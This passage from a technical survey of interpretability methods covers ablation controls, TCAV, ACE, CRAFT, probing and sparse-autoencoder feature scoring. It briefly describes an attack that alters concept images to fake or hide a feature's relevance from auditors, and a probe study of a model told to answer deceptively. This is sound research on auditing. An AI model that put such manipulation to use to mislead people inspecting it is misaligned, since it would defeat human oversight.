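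Kousar and Zia designed a stricter check. They calculated how an ablation changes a component's output, shuffled that change among the channels, and applied the shuffled version at the same place. The shuffled change was exactly as large as the real one but no longer matched what the component had computed. In the smallest MambaVision, shuffled and real ablations of single components did almost the same damage, with an average difference of 0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, a transformer that uses only attention, the two often differed by much more. In its first layer, the shuffled change did 10.1 points of damage, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation.

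The near-match in MambaVision is partly due to how little damage the single ablations did, only 0.34 points per component. When Kousar and Zia removed all the attention components together, the real ablation did 20.6 points of damage and the shuffled version did 7.8, even with the changes kept aligned across components. The content of the signals clearly mattered there, although the single ablations had barely shown it.

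## Scoring the relevance of human concepts

An ablation measures how much a network depends on a unit, but the experimenter still has to work out what the unit detects. Someone who wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra" may find that no single unit detects stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that starts from the concept instead. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It requires no retraining, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes.

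### From striped photographs to a score

To test the concept of stripes, the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary that separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, v, has length 1 and points at right angles to this boundary, toward the striped examples.

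Next, the user runs photographs of zebras through the network and computes, for each photograph x,

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

Here h(x) is the layer's activations, g is the part of the network that computes the zebra score from them, and ∇g is the gradient of that score with respect to the activations. S(x) is a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move toward stripes. In a layer with two neurons, v might be (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient (2, −1). Then S(x) = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.01 toward stripes would raise the zebra score by about 0.004.

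The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the derivative is positive:

TCAV = (zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

Unlike a picture of the same direction, this score depends on the later layers. But it keeps only the sign of each derivative. Suppose five zebra photographs give these derivatives for two concepts:

| Photograph | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
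| 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 5 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| TCAV score | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average derivative | 0.01 | 1.794 |

Stripes get a higher TCAV score than grass, although the zebra score is on average about 180 times as sensitive to grass as to stripes. Kim and colleagues chose the share of positive derivatives because it is easy to interpret, and they noted that one could use a measure that includes the size of the derivatives.

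The derivative also does not measure how much of the concept a photograph contains. If a bush hides a zebra's stripes, moving the activations toward stripes might greatly raise the zebra score, even though stripes contributed nothing to the current score. TCAV therefore measures what would change the output, which can differ from what produced it.

Any set of images yields a vector, even a set with nothing in common. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues fit the vector many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random photographs each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the scores differ from 0.5, the value expected from a random direction, and discard the concept if they don't. In one layer of GoogLeNet, dots had a high score for zebras, but this test removed them. Among the vectors that passed, stripes always ranked as the most important texture.

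Other results also matched common sense, such as a high score for red in fire engines. Some revealed biases, such as a high score for the concept "female" in the class "apron". Kim and colleagues tested the concept "arms" for dumbbells because an earlier visualization of the class had shown an arm holding the weight. With only 30 images for each concept, they found that "arms" scored higher than the other concepts they tried.

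### Captioned photographs and eye scans

Agreement with common sense is weak evidence, because a network may rely on something nobody expects. Kim and colleagues therefore made networks for which they could check the answer independently. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. Then they trained four networks, each on a version of the data with a different amount of noise in the captions. At a noise level of 30%, each photograph had a 30% chance of having its correct caption replaced with a random word, such as "rabbit".

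A network trained this way can learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on photographs without captions. The lower its accuracy on these, the more it had needed the caption. They also fitted one vector to the pictures and one to the captions. For the caption vector, they used captioned images with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

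For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the picture was always high. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. The scores therefore followed the independent check closely. The check is only approximate, because a network that used both the picture and the caption, but needed only one of them, would also keep its accuracy without captions.

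Kim and colleagues then asked 50 crowd workers to judge the same networks from saliency maps, made with integrated gradients or with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. For each class and type of map, a worker saw four photographs with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on a scale from 1 to 10. Workers got the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The two types of map never both led workers to the right answer.

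The result is evidence against using saliency maps to compare concepts. But the workers never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show how well people would use those scores.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an unrelated sign had a low one. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, which could explain why it often graded mild cases as 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give those aneurysms less weight. Nobody tested whether that change would fix the errors, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

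### What the examples contribute

A TCAV score depends on the few dozen example images as well as on the network. The vector points toward whatever separates the examples from the random photographs. When Kim and colleagues fitted a vector to photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because executives often wear pinstriped suits.

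Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that an attacker can manipulate relevance scores by making small changes to the example images, without changing the network. Their changes made the concept "corgi" appear important to the class "honeycomb". They could also make relevant concepts look irrelevant, such as stripes for zebras or scales for snakes. They measured relevance by the average derivative, so taking the derivative's size into account doesn't prevent the attack. Examples altered to mislead an analysis of one network also hid the importance of stripes in two networks with different designs. The attack worked better in some cases than others, and in one layer it barely changed the score of scales for green snakes. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes another attack on TCAV.

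Brown and Kvinge call the small set of examples a single point of failure. Repeating the analysis with new random photographs doesn't remove the effect of the altered examples, because those examples stay the same. The effect persisted across the 70 sets of random photographs they tried. An auditor therefore needs access to the right network and needs to know where the concept images came from.

Ordinary correlations can mislead in the same way without any attacker. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin lesion classifier on images that never contained a certain microscope artifact, then tested it on images in which the artifact appeared mostly with melanoma. The network could not have learned to rely on the artifact, but two scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high, probably because a vector fitted to such images points partly toward melanoma.

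Their alternative considers all the labelled concepts together, along with the correct diagnosis. For each layer, it divides the variation in activations into shares:

(shares of the concepts) + (share of the diagnosis) + (unexplained share) = 1

When two concepts could explain the same variation, the method attributes it to the one more strongly linked to the activations. In the last two layers of the clean network, the artifact's share stayed below 1% even when its correlation with melanoma in the test images reached 0.94. Rane and colleagues also trained networks with the artifact in an increasing percentage of melanoma images, up to 90%, and its share of the explained variation in the final score rose from about 0% to 43%.

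The rule for shared variation is a convention, so if a network used two closely correlated concepts, the weaker one would get little credit. A share in an early layer doesn't establish relevance, because the artifact was present in the early layers of the clean network and faded only later. Rane and colleagues therefore advise following a concept through several layers and then confirming the result with a separate test.

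They did this for a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Their method attributed the final score mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. Like ROAR, this tests a retrained network, not the original, but it suggests that the original had learned little else from the scans that predicted drinking.

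Even with good examples, the score may vary from one run to the next. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but the variance of the TCAV score may not shrink at all. If a concept has no effect, the true derivative is zero, so an estimate of it will be slightly positive or slightly negative at random, however small the error becomes.

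Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(S(x)/τ(x))

where τ(x) is the uncertainty in the derivative that comes from the choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If τ is 0.05, a derivative of 0.02 counts as 0.66 and a derivative of 0.2 counts as almost exactly 1. They also recommend fitting one vector to all the examples. The usual practice is to divide the examples among several vectors and average the scores, and a variant of their formula gives the same average with about a third less variance.

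This makes the score more stable, but it still doesn't measure the size of the effect. Under their assumptions, the vote is the probability that the derivative is positive. With enough examples, τ becomes so small that even a tiny positive derivative gives a vote of nearly 1.

### Concepts that nobody had to name

TCAV can test only the concepts that a user thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that finds concepts automatically. ACE cuts 50 photographs of a class into pieces at three levels of detail and enlarges each piece to the network's input size. It then groups pieces that produce similar activations and discards groups that come from only a few photographs. Each remaining group serves as the examples for one concept, which TCAV then scores. *FastCAV* (2025) describes a quicker way to compute the concept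 vectors, with similar results for TCAV and ACE.

People could easily recognise the groups. When asked to find the odd one out among six images, participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with concepts labelled by hand. To test whether the network relied on the concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues removed the highest-scoring ones from 1,000 photographs in 100 classes. Without the top five, Inception-v3 misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly.

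Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked for that class. They also pasted pieces of each class's top four concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these images to the intended class, so the arrangement of the parts hardly mattered for those classes.

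Cutting pieces out of photographs and filling in the gaps produces unnatural images, as do tests that remove pixels. ACE also puts each piece in only one group, and it sometimes splits a concept. For example, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similarly high scores.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, used ordinary rectangular crops instead, which many networks have already seen in training. Their method finds a small set of directions and describes the activations for each crop as a sum of them, using only positive amounts:

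a ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

Each v is a concept's direction, and each u is how much of that concept the crop contains. A crop of a man with a chainsaw might contain some "saw blade", some "jeans" and no "tree trunk".

To score the concepts, CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, a measure from the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. The computer multiplies each amount uᵢ by a random number mᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to get a class score Y. It repeats this many times. The index for concept i is

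Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all the other m's)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when everything except mᵢ is fixed. For example, if Y = 3m₁ + m₂, the variance of Y is proportional to 3² + 1² = 10. The first concept has an index of 9/10, the second has 1/10, and a concept that doesn't appear in Y has 0. If each concept matters only when the other is present, as in Y = m₁ × m₂, each has an index of 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction.

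Unlike the share of positive derivatives, a Sobol index measures the size of a concept's effect, but it doesn't show its sign. For example, Y = −3m₁ + m₂ gives the same indices as before, although the first concept now lowers the class score. Fel and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on more than 100,000 images. The class score fell faster when they removed concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score.

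They also tested whether the explanations helped people predict a network's output, not just one unit's activation. The table gives the accuracy of people who saw explanations divided by the accuracy of people who saw none, so 1 means no benefit.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Kinds of leaf | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM heatmaps | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
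| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped a great deal in the husky task, where the network had a bias that people had to discover, and slightly in the leaves task. None of the methods tested made people better at predicting the complex mistakes in the fox task.

### Relevance as attribution over concepts

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that these methods are all forms of dictionary learning, which means finding a set of directions that can rebuild the activations. They differ in the restrictions they place on the answer. ACE uses k-means clustering, which allows only one concept per activation. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows several concepts but no negative values. Principal component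 analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles to one another. Sparse autoencoders are also a form of dictionary learning, in which a network computes the amount of each concept and only a limited number of concepts can be active at once.

The choice of restriction affects which concepts a researcher finds. Fel and colleagues compared three options on ten ImageNet classes, with these results for ResNet-50 (lower is better in both columns):

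| Method | Relative error in rebuilding activations | Change in concepts between samples of images |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 |

They preferred NMF as a compromise. None of these restrictions involves the task, and neither does the training objective of sparse autoencoders. Grass, for example, may explain much of a network's response to photographs of St Bernards without helping it to recognise the breed.

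To measure relevance, they treat the amounts u₁ to uₖ as the inputs to the rest of the network. Any attribution method for pixels can then score concepts. The derivative in TCAV becomes the plain gradient with respect to u, and Fel and colleagues derived concept versions of seven other methods, including integrated gradients. They also adapted three tests:

- C-Deletion sets the concepts to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracks the class score. A faster fall is better.
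- C-Insertion starts with every concept at zero and puts them back in order of importance. A faster rise is better.
- C-μFidelity removes random groups of concepts and computes the correlation between the network's output and the scores of the removed concepts.

In the penultimate layer, some attribution methods give the best possible results on all three. The class score there is a weighted sum of the activations, y = a · w + b, and substituting the concepts for a gives

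y = u₁(v₁ · w) + u₂(v₂ · w) + … + uₖ(vₖ · w) + b

Each concept adds uᵢ(vᵢ · w) to the score, regardless of the amounts of the other concepts. Removing concepts in order of contribution, largest first, must therefore lower the score fastest. Suppose three concepts have amounts of 10, 1 and 2 and weights (vᵢ · w) of 0.5, 3 and 1. They contribute 5, 3 and 2, and with b = 0 the score is 10. Removing them in this order takes the score from 10 to 5, then 2, then 0. Removing them in order of the plain gradient, which is just the weight, takes it from 10 to 7, then 5, then 0.

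Fel and colleagues proved that activation times gradient, integrated gradients and two methods that remove concepts are optimal, because all four rank concepts by contribution. The proof does not apply to earlier layers, where concepts can interact. In their experiments on ResNet-50, scores were generally more faithful in later layers.

The theorem covers the ranking of concepts a method has already found, not whether those concepts are the right ones. It also applies only to the rebuilt activations, which, with a relative error of 0.57, can differ a good deal from the ones the network actually uses. A perfect result on the tests therefore doesn't guarantee a good account of the original network.

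The scores apply to individual images, so they can show more than a class average. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

### Reliance on simple and complex features

Relevance scores for thousands of features also let researchers study what kinds of feature a network relies on. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) used a version of CRAFT to extract 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50, about five for each neuron.

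They call a feature complex if the network needs many layers to compute it. For each of n layers, they measured how much information about the feature a linear probe could read from the activations, Iₗ, and defined complexity as

K = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)/n

Suppose a network has four layers and information is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour that a probe can read almost perfectly at every layer, with values of 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, has a complexity of 0.05. A feature that becomes readable only at the end, with values of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, has a complexity of 0.7. In the real network, the simple features included sky, sea and watermarks, and the most complex included whiskers and insect legs.

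The importance of a feature z was the average size of its contribution to the class score y:

Γ(z) = average of |z · ∂y/∂z|

Importance had no clear relationship with complexity after one pass through the training data, but after 90 passes the more complex features tended to be less important. The most important 1% of features became simpler during training, while the average complexity of all features rose and then levelled off. Fel and colleagues suggest that the network gradually learns shorter ways to compute the features it relies on most.

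That explanation is uncertain. The researchers extracted a new set of features at each stage, so different features may have entered the top 1%, rather than the same ones becoming simpler. Their measure also assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which they acknowledge is false early in training. Importance is an average, so it can understate features that appear in few photographs, such as insect legs. The study covers one network, and it supports a general preference for simple features more strongly than the claim that any particular complex feature is unimportant.

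### Successors since 2025

Recent methods still use concept deletion and insertion as their main tests, and the two can disagree. *FACE* (2025) introduces a successor to CRAFT and reports better results than both CRAFT and ICE, an earlier method that also uses NMF. For the two older methods on MobileNetV2, it gives these scores, with higher being better in both columns:

| Method | Concept insertion | Concept deletion |
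|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.916 | 0.346 |
| CRAFT | 0.886 | 0.646 |

ICE's top concepts were slightly better at restoring the prediction on their own, but removing CRAFT's top concepts damaged it much more. Shanklin and colleagues found the same conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness in text explanations. *ConEx* (2026), which uses vision-language models to find concepts without human labels, also reports insertion and deletion scores.

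*FaCT* (2025) objects to estimating relevance after training. CRAFT's concepts are a researcher's description of the activations, and the network doesn't use them directly to make its prediction, so their importance has to be estimated. FaCT builds the decomposition into the network's layers, so researchers can measure each concept's contribution to the output directly. The resulting networks remain competitive on ImageNet.

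Concept bottleneck models take a similar approach by first computing scores for a list of concepts and then predicting the class from those scores. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on ImageNet that kept or removed the three concepts with the largest contributions to each prediction:

| Concepts | Accuracy with only these three | Accuracy without these three |
|---|---|---|
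| Top three | 79.16% | 12.87% |
| Three random concepts that supported the prediction | 54.91% | 47.80% |

The random concepts sometimes included the top ones, so the real difference is probably larger. Such a test gives strong evidence that the model's prediction depends on those concept scores. It doesn't show that a score labelled "stripes" responds only to stripes, and *FaCT* notes that earlier models of this kind often gave unfaithful explanations. These designs also can't explain a network already trained without them.

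## Why correlation with a task does not establish use

Researchers often start looking for relevant features by running the network on many inputs, recording the activations, and checking which features are more active when the network does a certain thing. This step doesn't require gradients or ablations. It takes little compute because the same recordings can be used for every unit or latent, even though a large sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 latents.

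### Three measures and one covariance

Let z be a feature's activation on an input, and let y be 1 if the network calls the input a Labrador and 0 if it doesn't. Three common measures are

correlation = cov(z, y) / (sd(z) · sd(y))

difference of class means = (average z when y = 1) − (average z when y = 0)

probe coefficient = cov(z, y) / var(z)

Here cov is the covariance, which is positive when z and y tend to rise together, var is the variance, and sd is the standard deviation. The probe coefficient is the slope of the straight line that best predicts y from z. For a yes-or-no y, the difference of means is also the covariance divided by a positive number. The three measures therefore always have the same sign for a given feature, though they can rank features differently. The class selectivity index for units is also a rescaled difference of means.

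When a probe reads a whole layer at once, researchers usually report its accuracy, as evidence that the layer carries the information.

None of these measures involves g, the later part of the network. Suppose a layer has a unit for floppy ears and a unit for grass, and the Labrador score is 1 × ears + 0 × grass:

| Photographs | Ears | Grass | Labrador score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Labradors on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
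| 1 Labrador indoors | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 cow on grass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 cats indoors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grass unit's correlation with the score, difference of means and probe coefficient are all 0.5. A probe can read grass from this layer with perfect accuracy. But setting the grass unit to zero changes none of the eight scores.

A model can also use a unit that doesn't correlate with the task. If a third unit has an activation of 1 on every photograph, it can't correlate with anything because it never varies. But if the score is ears × third unit, removing the third unit makes every score zero.

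### What the probe learns by itself

Probe accuracy can also mislead because the probe is itself a trained model. A flexible probe with enough examples may learn the property itself, using activations that merely identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model.

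For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The tags mean nothing, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This has nothing to do with the class selectivity of units.)

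| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the second could have learned meaningless labels nearly as well. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer represented parts of speech no better.

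*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its control tag never changes, so the task rewards memorization and doesn't resemble language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how much information it takes to transmit the probe together with its labels, which avoids tuning the probe with control tasks. Researchers still use adapted versions of the controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier positions work more often, so a probe could succeed just by recognizing the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50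 main probes outperform this control.

Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses a feature. The grass probe in the example reads only one unit, which requires little memorization, but the model's output does not depend on that unit.

### Information the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that trained networks can carry information that does not help with their task. They trained some networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.79% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The accuracy was 82.93% for a network of the same design trained on the same number of pairs in mixed tenses.

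Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which an earlier model had learned from other text. When the researchers trained a network on the full data and started it with random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4%. But even with random starting vectors, networks that did not need tense for their task carried about as much information about it as those trained on mixed tenses.

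Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network decides whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter. They inserted a "c" after the first letter in half the strings, chosen at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it had no bearing on the answer. The probe did less well on smaller networks. They conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

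### Amnesic probing

One test is to remove what the probe found and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the directions it used from the activations. Then they trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and continued until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

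As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The first two columns of the table below show how well a probe could read each property before any deletions. The other two show how often BERT predicted the right word after the deletions. Before them, it was right about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
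|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily find where phrases start and end, but removing this information very slightly improved performance. Removing named-entity types lowered performance by about 11 points, although the probe for them had beaten guessing by only 7. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in performance was 0.085. Six properties are far too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a probe can easily find information that the task does not depend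 on.

The control is essential for the first row because removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had also removed other information.

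These figures come from runs in which BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, accuracy was about 57%, and removing phrase boundaries lowered it by about a point. The effect also varied greatly between words. Removing broad parts of speech lowered accuracy on hidden determiners such as "the" from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%.

The method removes only information that a linear probe can detect, and it also removes whatever correlates with the property. Elazar and colleagues sometimes found that probes on later layers could recover information the researchers had deleted from earlier ones. They therefore warn against drawing firm causal conclusions, and against ranking properties by how much deleting them hurts performance when the deletions differ so much in size.

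### A direction that matters and latents that don't

Even when a probe's direction affects a model's output, the latents that most resemble that direction may not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. The model judged statements true or false under an instruction to answer deceptively. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction did affect the output.

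They then compared two rankings of a sparse autoencoder's latents. One measures how closely a latent's direction aligns with the probe's, and the other measures the average size of the output's gradient with respect to the latent. The two top-100 lists had only 12 latents in common. Next, they removed sets of 16 latents chosen in different ways:

| How the 16 latents were chosen | Answers flipped |
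|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Gradient of the output | 5.4% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Contribution to the probe's output, counting activation | 17.6% |
| At random | 0.8% |

Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output about three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Ranking by the plain gradient did no better than ranking by alignment. One reason is that neither ranking accounts for how active a latent is, and removing a latent that is hardly ever active has little effect. Combining the probe with activations gave the most effective set, so probes can help find relevant latents. The study covers one layer of one model on one kind of task. Nearly all the flips were from "true" to "false", so the removals did not make the model more honest.

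### The first-order effect of an intervention

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define a target that includes both the gradient and the size of the change, for a stated intervention such as setting a latent to zero or adding 0.5 of its direction at the last token. Let H be the activations on a prompt, F(H) the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the change that the intervention makes to the activations. The target is

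α(Δ) = average over prompts of [Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. When the intervention sets a latent to zero, the product for each prompt is minus the latent's activation times gradient, as in attribution patching. α is a first-order effect, meaning the change that would follow if the gradient stayed the same throughout the intervention.

Guo and colleagues prove that recorded activations and outputs generally cannot determine α. Imagine a layer with two neurons and two prompts, with activations (1, 0) and (3, 0) and outputs 1 and 3. The function

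F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + t·x₂

fits these records for every value of t, because the second neuron is 0 on both prompts. But adding 1 to the second neuron changes the output by t, which could be 5, 0 or −5. Correlations, differences of means and probe coefficients all come from the records, so they are the same in each case and can't reveal even the sign of the effect.

The same problem arises whenever an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the prompts never differed. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten independent directions, while the models in the study have 768 to 4,096 dimensions at each token. In the groups of prompts Guo and colleagues evaluated, typically more than 99.9% of the length of a steering change lay outside the directions in which the prompts differed.

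Like the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues about pictures, this result depends on which functions count as possible. It shows that the records alone are not enough, but they might be if combined with some known regularity of trained networks. More varied prompts would also cover more directions, and anyone who has the model's weights can compute the gradient directly.

### Three ways a probe goes wrong

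A probe can mispredict an intervention even in directions that the prompts do cover. To turn a probe into a prediction, multiply its coefficient by the average change the intervention makes to the activation it reads. Guo and colleagues show that

probe's prediction − α = curvature term + omitted-variable term − covariance term

The curvature term (they call it a Stein residual) arises because a probe fits a straight line across different prompts, whose slope may differ from the gradient at each prompt. The omitted-variable term arises because other activations usually change along with the one the probe reads, but the intervention changes only some of them. The covariance term matters when the size of the intervention's change varies with the gradient across prompts, as it can in an ablation. It is zero for steering, which makes the same change on every prompt.

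Their examples isolate one term each. The last column gives the average change in output when someone actually makes the edit:

| Term | Activations on the prompts | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | α | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two neurons, always equal | The second neuron | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
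| Covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The middle row is the grass unit again. In the last row, the probe happens to match the actual change exactly, while α is twice as large because the gradient shrinks as the activation falls. A probe can therefore disagree with α and still correctly predict the effect of an intervention, so α needs to be checked against actual interventions.

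### Four models and their autoencoders

Guo and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one sparse autoencoder at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to test them. They grouped the test prompts by task, answer and length, so that a probe could not succeed just by telling one answer from another.

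For latents chosen by FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by importance, α was typically 2.8% to 4.6% of the size of the probe coefficient. Coefficients from such small groups are noisy, and noise alone can make them look too large. But in simulations where noise was the only difference, α was typically 6.7% to 22.6% of the size of the probe coefficient, so noise alone does not explain the overall gap. The gap was statistically significant for only 227 of the 756 individual pairs of latent and task.

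When the researchers steered by small amounts, α matched the effect almost perfectly. That is close to the definition of a gradient, so it mainly confirms that the calculation is correct. Ablating single latents is a harder test, because it removes the whole activation. The table shows how often each prediction had the right sign, among ablations that had any effect:

| Model | Gradient prediction | Probe prediction |
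|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probes did worse than a coin toss because they read only the last token of the prompt, and many latents are active only on earlier tokens. For those latents the probe predicts no change, which counts as a wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all the tokens of the prompt mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to α in 16% to 54% of cases. The gradient therefore does have an advantage, but its advantage over a better probe would be smaller than the table shows.

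One example shows how a ranking can mislead. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that FDFI ranked first for this task changed the probability only to 0.353. Removing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Both results were close to the gradient's predictions. Guo and colleagues chose the example after the main analysis, using a rule that required the latents chosen by α to have done better on the task than those chosen by FDFI, so it does not show how common the problem is. On a similar prompt about Lebanon, removing the 23rd latent raised the probability only from 0.448 to 0.462.

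To test whether α helps choose latents, they selected sets of up to ten in several ways and removed them on new prompts. The sets chosen by α had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, FDFI's sets had larger effects on average.

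Eleven tasks, with at most eleven test prompts in a group, are a narrow base for general claims, and the Llama results rest on only 23 pairs of latent and task. The predictions also become less accurate as steering gets stronger. When the researchers steered by as much as a latent's highest observed activation, α was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the FDFI-selected pairs. At five times that strength, it was off by that much for 65% to 74%. Adding up predictions for single latents can also fail. On a prompt about Italy, the gradients predicted that removing FDFI's ten latents together would make the right answer more likely, but that answer's probability fell from 0.622 to 0.562.

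## Intervening on features in language models

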